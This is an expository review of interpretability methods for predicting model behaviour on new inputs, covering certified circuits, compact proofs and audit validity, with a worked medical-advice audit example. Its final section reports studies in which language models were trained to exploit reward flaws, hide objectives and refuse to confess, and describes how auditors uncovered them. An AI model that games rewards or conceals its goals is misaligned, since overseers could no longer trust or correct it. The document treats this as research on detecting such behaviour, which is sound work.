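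### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent on familiar sentences, but from 0 to 66.2 per cent on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where guessing would give 50. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will judge that it does.

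D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences on ordinary pictures did not reliably indicate which classifiers would do better on pixelated ones.

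When copies of a model fail differently, the cause is underspecification, meaning that the training data left the choice of rule open and chance details of training settled it. This differs from a training set that rewards the wrong cue, which makes all copies fail alike. In one of D'Amour and colleagues' examples, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous. Any accurate classifier would tend to rely on the ink, so all copies would fail in the same way without it.

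Later work found that these choices often fall into a few groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted McCoy's 100 models by the position of their weights in the loss landscape and got essentially the same two groups as when they sorted them by performance on sentences with overlapping words. The groups lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar findings for other models, in which each cluster of behaviour has its own basin and internal mechanisms. If models fall into a few groups, identifying a model's group from familiar inputs may be enough to predict its behaviour on new ones.

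### Forecasting a rule from attention

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 270 small transformers that label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `))`. The new strings, such as `)(`, satisfied only the equal-count rule, so a model's labels for them show which rule it follows.

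Li and colleagues varied the number of layers from one to three, as well as the number of attention heads, the random seeds and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All the models labelled at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 models followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. They did not follow this rule on familiar strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the false ones.

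To forecast the rule, Li and colleagues looked at how strongly each head attended to each bracket when the model reached the end of a familiar string. In `()))`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones from the third position onwards, so the last two positions violate the nesting rule. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to the violating positions from its attention to the others. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

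They expected models with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head labelled more than half of the new strings by that rule. But only 68 per cent of the models that mostly followed the rule had a hierarchical head, so the forecast missed the rest.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb is always the one in the main clause, so a model can learn either to move the first auxiliary or to move the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The predictive sign was an attention head in the first three layers that, just before the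 question began, placed more than 20 per cent of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences.

The table shows how well three kinds of evidence ranked models that were not used to fit the predictor. For the attention statistics, a standard statistical classifier combined five general measures, such as the largest attention weight.

| AUROC for the rule on new inputs | Brackets, random split | Brackets, unseen settings | Questions |
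|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 | – |

On a random split, the settings alone gave the best predictions, because depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns. For example, no one-layer model learned the nesting rule or had a hierarchical head, which made these models easy to classify.

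For the middle column, Li and colleagues held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay, and ranked them against one another. The fall to 0.54 for the settings alone was almost inevitable in this test, because the held-out models differ only in their seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect. The scores of 0.73 and 0.75 are more informative because they show that attention on familiar strings contains some information about the rule that the training settings do not.

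### A sign need not be a cause

An attention pattern can indicate which rule a model follows without helping the model follow it. To check this, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly, then retested the models on the new strings.

Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. In models with violation-detecting heads, spreading attention evenly across positions weakened the rule, as expected if those heads help models follow it. In models with sign-matching heads, the same change strengthened the rule, so these heads had been suppressing it even though they were more common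 in models that followed it. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

The reversal does not apply directly to the signs used for the forecasts, because Li and colleagues classified the heads in this test by their attention on the new strings. When they classified them on familiar strings, as they had for the forecasts, spreading attention evenly tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. This difference may arise because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. The question models showed no reversal either. Ablating their predictive heads changed how often the models followed the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads were useful for forecasting the rule but did not contribute noticeably to it.

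An internal sign could predict a behaviour yet work against it if the two share a cause. Suppose learning to track nesting creates the components that apply the rule and, as a side effect, a head that interferes with them. The head would then occur mainly in models that follow the rule, but removing it would make them follow the rule more closely. Li and colleagues consider such a side effect possible, but also suggest that the heads may instead malfunction on new strings.

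An auditor can use an internal sign to decide which models need more testing, provided the sign is associated with the behaviour in models of that kind. But someone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know the mechanism that produces it. For example, a developer who removed the sign-matching heads to stop a model from following the nesting rule would get the opposite effect.

Ablation on familiar inputs may not identify the mechanism. Forcing the models to spread attention evenly substantially changed their behaviour on the new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the two effects were weakly correlated across models (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that other components may compensate on familiar strings but not on new ones.

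### From hundreds of models to one

An auditor usually has a single model whose behaviour on Q is unknown. Li and colleagues had hundreds and could test them all on the new inputs. They chose the hierarchical heads partly by intuition, so an auditor with one model might have guessed the same indicator, but could not have known how reliable it was.

Li and colleagues' figures imply that 53 of the 79 question models, or 67 per cent, mostly followed the main-clause rule. The share was 76 per cent among the 59 models with the predictive head and 40 per cent among the 20 without it. Finding the head in one more model of this kind would therefore raise the probability that it mostly follows the main-clause rule only from 67 to 76 per cent.

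The gain may be modest partly because the internal sign is ambiguous in the same way as the outputs. In familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it could be tracking either property.

The forecast also depends on knowing which rules a model might have learned. A predictor built to distinguish counting from nesting would have missed the 18 models that relied only on the first bracket. Real tasks seldom come with a short list of possible rules. Li and colleagues also warn that individual heads have less distinct roles in larger models. Training a set of comparison models would help measure how reliably an internal sign predicts behaviour, but the lower scores on unseen settings suggest that these models need to closely resemble the one being audited.

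### Evidence from image and language models

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for signs that don't require a list of candidate rules. For each class of familiar pictures, they measured how many dimensions the activations occupy, giving more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. They also measured utility, which falls when a network compresses the variation within a class inefficiently. Among networks with similar accuracy on familiar pictures, those with lower values on both measures tended to have activations that worked less well for classifying new kinds of object. The researchers trained a new linear classifier for each new set of classes, so they tested how useful the activations were, not how the unchanged network behaved.

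They then applied the measures to public image models that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. Across 14 architectures and nine new datasets, the measures identified the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37 per cent of comparisons, although that figure covers all 20 architectures in the study.

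The measures favoured the newer weights for only one of the 14 architectures, so most of their success comes from the older weights generally doing better. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The measures also failed to predict accuracy on corrupted pictures of familiar classes. The best predictor of that accuracy was accuracy on ordinary pictures, which fits the agreement-on-the-line results.

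In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed a three-step method that works on a single language model, and applied it mainly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of their tasks is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits.

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the activations that carries a key intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
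2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part of its activations into several familiar prompts.
3. Check whether the answers to the familiar prompts change as the known algorithm predicts. If they do, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

On familiar price questions, this method identified correct answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.955 for an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt. When the currency format changed, the method scored 0.856, while the probe fell to 0.627. The method did best on eight of the ten shifts that Huang and colleagues tested.

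This removes the need for hundreds of models, but the method has to read the activations on the new inputs. An auditor could therefore use it to flag doubtful answers as they arrive, but not to forecast failures from familiar inputs alone. It also needs an algorithm that researchers have already identified. The shifts changed details such as spelling or language but kept the task the same. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

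### Controlled shifts and the history of training

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an interpretation as a hypothesis and test it on inputs changed in controlled ways. The proposed mechanism should still work on the new inputs, but any shortcut that could explain the familiar results equally well should fail. McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs meet these conditions because only a model that uses syntax should still succeed on them. A good interpretation should let researchers predict both whether a model will succeed and which interventions would change the result.

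The sign-matching heads, which indicate the nesting rule but suppress it, show why the test of interventions is necessary. Biderman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' experiment as an example of confirming a link between a mechanism and a behaviour, but for these heads it confirmed an association and ruled out the obvious causal story. (Naomi Saphra is an author of both papers.)

Biderman and colleagues also want researchers to study how training produces a behaviour. One of their examples is neurons that respond to only one class of input. Later studies found that these neurons, which once seemed a promising basis for interpretation, harmed performance and were left over from early training.

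The rule based on the first bracket may be a similar leftover. Many one-layer models appeared to apply it to new strings for part of training, but only models trained without weight decay still did so at the end. Li and colleagues suspect that the finished models still contain the components for this rule but suppress them on familiar strings. An auditor could notice the rule in copies saved early in training if the model once relied on it for familiar strings too, but the experiment did not establish whether any model did.

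## Can agreement be proved for a whole range of inputs?

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs from P can bound how often it disagrees with its network on that distribution, but can't rule out disagreement on untested inputs. A proof can show that the circuit's output stays within a stated tolerance of the network's for every input in a set Z. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it also holds for any deployment distribution Q that produces only inputs in Z.

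Suppose a network with one input x computes 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and a circuit keeps the first neuron but sets the second to zero. At x = 0.9 both output 1.8, so they agree exactly. Over the range Z from x = 0.7 to x = 1.1, their outputs differ by ReLU(x − 1), which is largest at x = 1.1, where it equals 0.1. The circuit therefore agrees with the network throughout Z at a tolerance of 0.1, but not at 0.05.

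### One input for the network and its circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits with such a guarantee. They call a circuit input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a distance ε of at least one of the supplied inputs. Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it set to fixed values, and δ is the tolerance. In their experiments the inputs are images, and the region around each one contains every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.

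A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a region. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single network. They feed both halves the same input and use the verifier to try to bound the difference between their outputs.

The bound is much tighter when the network and the circuit are given the same input. In the example, the network's output ranges from 1.4 to 2.3 on Z and the circuit's from 1.4 to 2.2, so the ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 0.9. When both receive the same x, the term 2·ReLU(x) cancels out of the difference.

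The verifier still has to handle ReLU(x − 1), whose incoming sum can be negative or positive on Z. It can split Z at x = 1, because the difference is 0 below that point and x − 1 above it. This is exact, but each split can double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons could produce over a billion. Alternatively, the verifier can bound the neuron's output between straight lines, which is faster but looser. The upper line rises from 0 at x = 0.7 to 0.1 at x = 1.1, so it allows an output of 0.05 at x = 0.9, where the neuron outputs 0. In a large network, such gaps can add up until the bound is useless.

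To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and try to remove one component at a time. They keep a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining components still agree with the full network. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on the supplied images, usually three at a time. They then gave these sampled circuits to the verifier.

| Network | ε | Sampled circuits that passed | Time to find a certified circuit |
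|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 34 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 objects, 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Runway images, 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The sampled searches took less than a second on average. The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, with 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for the digits. They were all guaranteed to pass the final check because the search had already used it. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of checks that ran out of time.

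A sampled circuit fails if it exceeds the tolerance at even one point in the region, so the table does not show how often the circuits disagree with their networks. With ε reduced to 0.007, 74 per cent of the sampled circuits for CIFAR-10 passed. These networks are continuous, so a circuit strictly within the tolerance at a point stays within it over some region around that point. Hadad and colleagues' claim that even infinitesimal perturbations break the faithfulness of sampled circuits is therefore too strong.

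The pass rate also depends on how agreement is measured. For the three classifiers, the table compares only the score of the correct class, so a circuit can pass and still choose a different label. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed, compared with 6 per cent when they required every digit's score to stay within 4 of the network's.

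### A range of replacement activations

How closely a circuit matches its network also depends on the activations substituted for those of the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if it stays within the tolerance for all the replacement activations that inputs in a region can produce. The circuit receives a given image x, while the full network receives any image z from the region and provides the replacement activations. The verifier then checks that the circuit's output stays close to the network's output for x.

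Of the circuits found with zeros as replacements, 38 to 58 per cent passed this check, depending on the network. With average activations as replacements, 33 to 63 per cent passed. Finding a certified circuit took from 3 minutes for the runway images to 90 minutes for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 pass rates are the least certain, because 31 per cent of those checks ran out of time.

This guarantee is easy to obtain over a small region. If z could only be x itself, the replacements would equal the original activations, and even an empty circuit would match the network. For the digits, the certified circuits averaged 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 23.2 at ε = 0.05. In one run that required both guarantees, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results.

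Widening the region also enlarges input-robust circuits. As ε rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average circuit for the digits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The circuit proved for the wider region is therefore almost the whole network and explains little. Even the wider region is narrow, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving a digit sideways by one pixel can change the pixels at its edge by nearly 1, about twenty times the limit.

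Even complete agreement would not identify the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network whose six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0 from two binary inputs, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, which always gives x₂. The first component alone also gives x₂, as do the second and fourth combined with ⊕. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, so a proof of agreement could not distinguish between them.

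### Would other examples have produced the same circuit?

Hadad and colleagues' guarantees concern a fixed circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a slightly different set of examples would have led to a different circuit. Their method can use any circuit search.

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
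2. Run the search on the remaining examples and note which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the votes for each component.
4. Mark a component "in" if the votes show with high confidence that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold τ. Mark it "out" if its chance of being left out exceeds τ, and otherwise abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the components marked "in". The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one example:

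r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose someone replaces r examples. Step 1 deletes all of them with probability pʳ, in which case the search runs on the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore lower a component's chance of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. A component whose chance began above τ keeps a majority of the votes if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

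For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the ratio of the logarithms is 5.67, so r is 5. Five edits can lower the chance from 0.95 to 0.54 at worst. For p = 0.5, the ratio is 0.86 and r is 0, because a single edit could lower the chance to 0.45.

This argument, like the paper's proof, shows that the majority vote stays the same, but not that a component still meets the stricter threshold. If a component's chance fell from 0.95 to 0.54, a new run would abstain and leave it out of the circuit. The new run could also add components on which the method first abstained. Anani and colleagues' claim that the circuit "provably remains unchanged" therefore goes further than their proof.

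A higher p increases r but leaves the search with less data. For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used 50 examples per class and a p of 0.6, which gives r = 1. For language, they used 100 prompts and a p of up to 0.99, which gives an r of up to 59. At p = 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs keep none. A large r is not evidence that a circuit is correct, since a search that didn't use its data would return the same circuit every time.

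The method needs little computation because the runs can share most of it. Certifying an image circuit took 2.4 times as long as finding an ordinary one.

### Certified circuits on shifted data

Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and tested them on familiar and shifted images. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
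|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Blurred images | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Unusual poses, settings and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet, for example, they kept 34 per cent of the components, while the ordinary circuits kept 70 per cent. Anani and colleagues suggest that abstaining removes components that respond to accompanying objects. For the class "digital watch", the method kept neurons that respond to watch faces and abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists.

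These accuracies do not measure how faithful the circuits are to the network. On the photographs selected to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the network 7 per cent, so their answers differ on at least 87 per cent of the images. Anani and colleagues also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. The certified circuits may well isolate the network's information about each class, but an auditor who used them to predict the network's mistakes would badly overestimate its accuracy.

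The theorem does not cover the improvement on shifted images, which is an experimental result. For each test set, Anani and colleagues reported accuracy at the best-performing circuit size, which makes both kinds of circuit look better. The gain depended on the model and the search method. In a vision transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. In ResNet-101, when the search ranked components by activation, accuracy on the photographs selected to fool classifiers rose only from 0.20 to 0.36.

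For language, Anani and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a harder version of it and the greater-than task. Certified and ordinary circuits both answered all the familiar prompts correctly, but the certified ones used 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. When they added distracting clauses to the prompts, certified circuits scored 0.91 on the harder task, ordinary circuits 0.85 and the full network 0.79. On the other two tasks, all three scored at least 0.98.

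The r edits may introduce any examples, however unusual, but the guarantee covers only which components the search selects, not how much the circuit can differ from the network on any input. Hadad and colleagues' proofs do limit that difference, but they don't show that other images would lead to the same circuit. If an auditor switches from one hospital's scans to another's, neither guarantee applies, because every example changes and the new scans lie far outside the small regions around the old ones.

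### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, one can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Average accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, was 99.92 per cent. Each extra number would multiply the count of inputs by 64, so they looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work, which is that the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

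One of these proofs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. A network must be right on a given sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences that use only numbers from that sequence and have the same largest and last numbers. This proof needed about four million times less computation and established an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent on average. Even shorter proofs, which relied more heavily on the explanation, cut the computation by up to another factor of 16, but the best of them established a minimum of only 70.2 per cent.

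The bounds loosen because the proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If twenty parts of a network could each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction, a proof that treats them separately must allow for a total shift of 2, even if the shifts mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated several weight matrices one by one. The error in the matrices' product was small, but its worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger and made the bound on accuracy trivial.

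Proving that two networks are accurate also limits how often they can disagree. They can give different answers only where at least one of them is wrong, so if both are proven to be 95.3 per cent accurate, they disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of inputs. If both are proven to be 70.2 per cent accurate, the limit is 59.6 per cent. These limits are calculated over all sequences of four numbers, weighted equally, and do not apply to sequences of five.

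*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the approach to networks that learn operations from group theory. Its proofs construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. An answer counts as proven when the idealised network's lead exceeds that distance. The proofs gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. For one network, the proof guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy when based on one explanation but only 0 per cent when based on another. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations found by other methods. But a bound may also be weak because the proof technique was too crude, even if the explanation is correct.

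*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes to build such proofs from crosscoders, a type of feature dictionary, but leaves a formal proof for one circuit to future work. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and Hadad and colleagues' method are still limited to small models because both are hard to scale to modern transformers.

### Do small numerical regions mean anything for text?

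A word cannot change slightly the way a pixel in an image can. A verifier could examine a small region around a word's embedding, but if the region contains no other word's embedding, the proof covers only the original text and vectors that no text produces. A region wide enough to include a second word would contain many more such vectors, and the verifier would have to cover them all, which would loosen the bound.

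Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a fixed list of 1,280 prompts instead of a whole range of inputs. The task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Standard transformers contain operations that are difficult for a solver, so Somani rebuilt a model the size of GPT-2 Small, removing its normalisation steps and replacing attention heads with short programs, among other changes. A circuit with three edges then followed the correct rule on all 1,280 prompts, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds. Somani states that the result applies only to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts. The solver also found a counterexample outside the list.

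For a finite list, running the circuit on each prompt would establish the same agreement. The solver adds a guarantee about a continuous region around the circuit's final activations, from which the model calculates the score of each quotation mark. If the right mark leads by m, and u and v are the lists of weights that produce the two scores, the choice stays the same as long as no activation changes by as much as

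m / Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|.

For example, if the lead is 3 and the weight differences add up to 200, the limit is 0.015. Somani's smallest limit was 0.01515. But a new prompt may move the activations much further, and the proof does not show which activations in the region real prompts would produce.

Exact agreement can also require a much larger circuit. For closing brackets, a task with the same structure but different symbols, small circuits repeatedly came close to exact agreement but made mistakes on prompts other than those used to find them. The only exact circuit that Somani found for this task kept all 144 attention heads.

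## What may an audit conclude about new kinds of input?

An audit of an AI model is a formal review of how the model performs, or of whether its developer follows the relevant rules and standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify leading AI companies' safety claims using non-public information, such as training records, interviews with staff and the model's internals.

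An auditor with access to a model's internals could use any of the methods in the earlier sections. The auditor might use a probe to test whether the model represents a patient's ethnicity, or a circuit to explain how it reaches a decision. The auditor can check the resulting description only on a limited set of inputs, but the people who rely on the audit want to know how the model will behave in use.

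### The missing premise

The argument from internal evidence to a verdict on safety has three steps. As before, P is the source of the tested inputs and Q is the source of the inputs in use.

1. The description matches the model on P.
2. The description predicts safe behaviour on Q.
3. Therefore the model will behave safely on Q.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because the description and the model may differ on Q. The argument needs a further premise, that the match extends from P to Q. If the model behaves unsafely on some input, then either the description predicts unsafe behaviour there too, or the description and the model disagree. Therefore

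model's unsafe rate on Q ≤ unsafe rate predicted for Q + disagreement rate on Q.

An auditor can work out the predicted rate from the description, but a test on P measures disagreement only on P. Even if the test finds no disagreement, the model could still behave unsafely on kinds of input that P doesn't include.

Overlap between P and Q can support the premise. If Q contains the same kinds of input as P in different proportions, the ratio bound from an earlier section turns a low disagreement rate on P into an upper limit on the disagreement rate on Q. To apply this bound, the auditor has to know roughly what Q contains.

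The auditor can also change the inputs deliberately, such as by translating or lengthening them, and repeat the comparison. The results are direct evidence about the changes tested and weaker evidence about others. For example, one probe from Kramár and colleagues caught nearly all attacks in long prompts but missed many that developed over several turns of conversation.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, but the sets in Hadad and colleagues' proofs contain only slight changes to particular images.

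Finally, the auditor may know that the model's mechanism doesn't depend on the property that changes. If software deletes a field before the text reaches the model, the output can't depend on that field on any input. A mechanism inferred from experiments on P gives less support for conclusions about Q, because parts of the model that hardly matter on P may matter a lot on Q, as the attention heads did in Li and colleagues' bracket models.

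In practice, a match on tested inputs often fails to extend to new ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study it cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, models with strong test results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions, although the review doesn't report how many such answers there were.

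Both studies concern behavioural tests, but Bengio and colleagues also see limits in internal evidence, writing that interpretability methods need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. They think nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### An audit of a medical-advice model

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient's symptoms and recommends one of four levels of urgency, from home care to an ambulance. An auditor receives 3,000 notes in English from doctors at one hospital. The notes contain no names, but each has a field for the patient's ethnicity.

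The auditor trains a linear probe to read the ethnicity field from the activations at one layer, then builds a copy of the model that removes the probe's direction from those activations. The copy and the model recommend different levels for 6 of the 3,000 notes, or 0.2 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the disagreement rate on such notes is below about 0.4 per cent. The auditor also changes the ethnicity field in every note, and the model's recommendation never changes. In the audit report, the auditor concludes that the model does not use the patient's ethnicity.

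The copy is the description in this argument. The auditor assumes that the copy can't use ethnicity and infers that the model, which behaves like the copy, doesn't use it either. But removing one direction may leave the same information in other directions, as Ying and colleagues found with truth probes. Changing the field is a more direct test, but it doesn't test whether the model uses ethnicity that it infers from other words.

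The conclusion may also fail on new inputs. Suppose the developer later lets patients write to the model directly, and many sign their messages. The model might infer ethnicity from certain names and recommend too low a level for one in ten messages with those names. Neither test could have revealed this, because the notes contained no names. If 40 per cent of the new messages contain such names, 4 per cent of all recommendations for the new messages would be too low for this reason.

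Even on the hospital's notes, the 0.2 per cent is an average. If all six differences occurred among 60 notes about chest pain, the rate for chest pain would be 10 per cent. The measure also compares only the level of urgency, so it can miss changes in the rest of the advice.

A more defensible version of the claim would be:

> We compared version 2.1 of the model with a copy that lacks the direction that a linear probe at layer 40 uses to read the ethnicity field. We tested both on 3,000 English notes, without names, written by doctors at one hospital. The two recommended different levels of urgency for 0.2 per cent of the notes. At 95 per cent confidence, the rate for such notes is below 0.4 per cent, which is within the agreed tolerance of 0.5 per cent. Changing the field itself never changed the recommended level. We did not test names, messages from patients, other languages or the rest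 of the advice, and we had too few notes to test each medical condition separately. A new test is necessary if the developer retrains the model, changes its instructions, or offers it to patients, another hospital or speakers of another language.

This wording specifies the description, measure, tolerance, inputs and untested conditions, and the events that require a new test. It also drops the claim that the model does not use ethnicity. To support that claim, the auditor would have to rule out every route by which ethnicity could affect the model.

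Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that findings from audits in general include "explicit assumptions and validity conditions" and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would review a company in depth at regular intervals, return after major events such as a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the parts that change quickly. For the medical model, automatic monitoring could count messages in languages the audit did not cover.

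The auditor can also extend the claim by testing more kinds of input. Suppose she swaps the names in 1,000 English messages from patients and the recommendation never changes. The rate at which such a swap changes it is then below about 0.3 per cent. For the ethnicity field in doctors' notes, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If 60 per cent of future messages are notes like those tested, 38 per cent are English messages from patients and 2 per cent are in other languages, the overall limit is

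0.60 × 0.1% + 0.38 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.2%.

The untested languages account for 2 of the 2.2 percentage points, because nothing rules out a change in all of those messages. Testing another 10,000 hospital notes would hardly lower the limit, but a modest test in the other languages could lower it much more. The calculation assumes that the expected shares are right and that future messages of each kind resemble the tested ones. Because it combines two limits at 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence is only 90 per cent.

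### Searching for hidden objectives

In the medical example, the auditor knows which property to test. Often nobody knows what might be wrong with a model, so the auditor has to search for it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. This suggests that access to a model's internals can help uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much the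 tools contributed.

AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) allows a larger comparison. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Another language model, the investigator, questioned each version with the help of different tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

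The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which didn't read activations, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. It used another language model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

The five tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a stronger method of training models not to confess, the five tools did slightly worse than conversation alone on both kinds of model.

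Three of the internal tools used only activations from 50 generic prompts, yet many of the hidden behaviours appear only in particular situations. For example, one group of models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a feature dictionary. The dictionary showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy. Activations on generic inputs can therefore contain hints about behaviour on more specific ones.

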